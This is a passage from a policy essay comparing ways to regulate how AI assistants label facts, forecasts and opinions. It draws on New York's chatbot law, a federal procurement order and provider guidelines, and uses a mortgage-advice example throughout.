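The **"verified" label** raises the fewest problems because the law does not have to require it. The law could instead let providers print "verified" only after a defined check. This rule would restrict a misleading commercial claim, which the First Amendment does not protect.

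### Rules that already apply

Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold ongoing conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Several also bar providers from presenting a bot as a mental health professional, and Colorado's law covers other licensed professions, including lawyers. These rules concern what users are told about the chatbot itself, and the common themes the paper identifies do not include separating facts from opinions.

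New York has gone further for minors. On 28 October 2026, less than a month before the veto, Hochul signed S9051-B, which prohibits a list of "unsafe AI companion features". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which summarises the bill text, lists outputs "framed as the chatbot's personal opinions" among them, whether or not the user asked for an opinion. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild confirms this item. Gonzalez's description when she introduced the bill was slightly different, and the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* refers to outputs suggesting that the chatbot "has personal opinions, pronouns, and experiences human emotions". The signed version therefore targets how an answer is framed and does not ban evaluative answers as such.

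The law is also likely to affect adults. A company may offer the listed features only to users it has checked are not minors, so an adult borrower whose age it never checked would get the restricted version. The definition covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, with narrow exemptions for tools that cannot discuss anything outside a specified purpose. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council complained that an earlier version would cover homework tools, coding assistants and research assistants. No court has yet decided whether the signed version covers general assistants, but its wording suggests that it does. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

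This law could discourage labels. An assistant that writes "In my opinion, a two-year fix suits you better" has framed its output as a personal opinion, one of the features the law lists. Without "In my opinion", the sentence may well be lawful, but it looks more like a fact. An "opinion" label might also count as the forbidden framing, so a New York drafter would be wise to use "advice" or "judgement" and to say what the advice rests on. Another listed feature is using "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. If those matters include finances, an assistant could not use the income that an unchecked borrower mentioned yesterday, and its advice would suit the borrower less. The ban on flattery may help, since it discourages an assistant from endorsing whichever mortgage the borrower already prefers.

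The federal government has used its purchasing power instead. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideologically neutral" models do not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, including diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House budget office's guidance, issued that December, relies mainly on paperwork, such as acceptable-use policies and model documentation, and on a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

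The order gives providers a financial reason to express uncertainty, and it avoids some constitutional problems because the government, like any customer, can specify what it wants to buy. But it doesn't require providers to label sentences, and it doesn't cover the borrower's private chat. It also shows why people with very different politics might distrust a mandate. An administration that defines ideological dogma for purchasing could try to define opinion for labelling.

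Providers also have their own rules. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that an assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does. The original 2024 version ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order makes sense for (1), the central bank's last decision. It suits (3) badly, because a flat prediction of two cuts that happened to come true would rank above an honest estimate of 65%.

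In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also discourages deliberate vagueness and asks Claude, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Mortgage advice is not a divisive political issue, so (5) would mainly need to be honest about how little the model knows about the borrower. Neither company promises to mark facts, forecasts and opinions separately. Both documents describe behaviour the companies are aiming for, so a user would struggle to show from one overconfident answer that the company had broken a promise.

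### Three designs for the mortgage answer

| Design | Who gains most | Who checks | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to label | Borrowers, including those whose provider would never label voluntarily | A regulator that samples answers | Mark almost everything "unchecked claim" |
| A shield for good labelling | Providers, if they face lawsuits worth avoiding | A judge, after somebody has lost money and sued | Reword facts as forecasts and generate cautions for them |
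| A published standard, enforced when a company breaks its promise | Careful providers and their users | Consumer-protection agencies, outside auditors and competitors | Promise very little, or leave when the results are bad |

Under a duty, any assistant the borrower chose would have to label all six sentences. The provider would have to look up the central bank's decision for (1), or admit that it had not. "Unchecked claim" is always the honest label that takes the least work for a factual sentence, so the law would also need to list common facts that a provider must check, such as official interest rates and tax thresholds.

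New York's penalty would be too harsh if applied to sentence labels. If 22% of six-sentence answers contained a wrong label, as estimated earlier, a provider giving a million such answers a day would owe up to $220 million daily at $1,000 per faulty answer. It would probably stop answering questions about mortgages or use only the vaguest labels. A regulator should therefore penalise a provider whose audited error rate exceeds a limit, and leave single mistakes to ordinary liability.

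A shield would cover (3) and the forecasts in (4), and perhaps (5), but it would not help the borrower with (1) or (2) unless it also covered false facts. It also might not persuade providers to label anything. Suppose one answer in a million leads to a successful claim for £3,000 over a failed forecast. The provider's expected liability is 0.3 pence per answer, so it would not spend a penny per answer on labels and cautions. If false facts cost it ten times as much, a shield covering those would be worth 3 pence per answer and the provider would probably label. But the borrower who overpaid Lender X because of (2) would then lose the best claim available. A legislature could instead create new liability for unlabelled forecasts and shield providers that label them, which would amount to a duty to label enforced by private lawsuits rather than a regulator.

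The shield also gives providers a reason to present checkable facts as forecasts. An assistant could say "Lender X will probably have the cheapest two-year fix when you apply" instead of stating which lender is cheapest today, which the provider could check. The model could then easily add three plausible risks to the forecast. A judge would see the sentence only if a borrower lost enough money to sue.

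Under a voluntary standard, a standards body would publish definitions of "verified", "forecast" and the other labels, and set limits on errors. A provider that advertised compliance and then printed "verified" on unchecked prices would be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can already punish. Providers would not have to join, as with the British press code, so a borrower who used an assistant outside the scheme would get the same six unmarked sentences as now.

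Providers can also weaken a voluntary promise by wording it vaguely. A provider that says "We strive to distinguish facts from forecasts" has committed to almost nothing. The standards body should therefore license a fixed label that a provider may use only if it accepts the full terms, publishes its audited error rates and agrees to give several months' notice before leaving. Without the notice period, a provider could leave just before a bad audit was published.

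For the United States, a published standard is the best place to start. It creates little constitutional risk, and its audits would produce the error rates needed to design a later duty. A statute should still restrict how all providers use the word "verified", including those that never adopt the standard, because misuse would damage the label for everyone. A duty covering loans and other financial products could follow if an experiment showed that labels improved borrowers' decisions. Legislatures elsewhere may reasonably begin with that duty, and the EU already requires a similar separation in investment recommendations.

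### What a shield would draw out

The securities safe harbor denies some investors a remedy for a bad forecast so that all investors can hear estimates only a company's managers can make. Outsiders could not easily reconstruct the $500 million figure because they don't know which customers are about to sign or how the new factory is performing.

That exchange makes little sense for (3). Assistants already forecast interest rates on request without a shield. These forecasts usually draw on published inflation figures, market prices and news reports, which other forecasters can use too. If one provider stopped giving them, the borrower could ask another or look up the rates implied by market prices. A shield would remove whatever small chance borrowers have of compensation and bring them no forecasts they could not already get.

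A defender of the shield can reply that there are plenty of forecasts but little candour about them, which only the provider can supply. Outsiders cannot see that the system's own estimate was 55% when the answer said "likely", or that its rate forecasts did worse than the market's last year. Disclosing this may also increase the provider's legal risk, because anyone who sues can use a poor published record as evidence. A competitor that keeps no records avoids that risk. On this view, the law should protect a provider that states a probability, gives the assumptions and publishes its results.

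The reply correctly identifies what is missing, but legal risk may not be the main reason it is missing. Raters and users also tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Few people bring such lawsuits, so immunity from them would do little for a provider that loses customers by writing "55%". A duty on all providers deals with that problem better, because no competitor could then win customers by hiding uncertainty.

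A narrow shield could still accompany a duty or a standard. Under it, a provider would not be liable for a failed forecast if the stated probability matched the estimate that its system recorded at the time, and if the provider had published its past results. If the recorded and stated probabilities were both 55%, a judge could dismiss the borrower's claim on the documents alone. If the recorded estimate was 30% and the answer said "likely", the shield would not apply. Courts would probably reach the same results without the shield, because an honest 55% forecast does not become false when the event fails to happen. But with the shield, a provider deciding whether to show borrowers the number would know in advance whether it could be held liable for a failed forecast.
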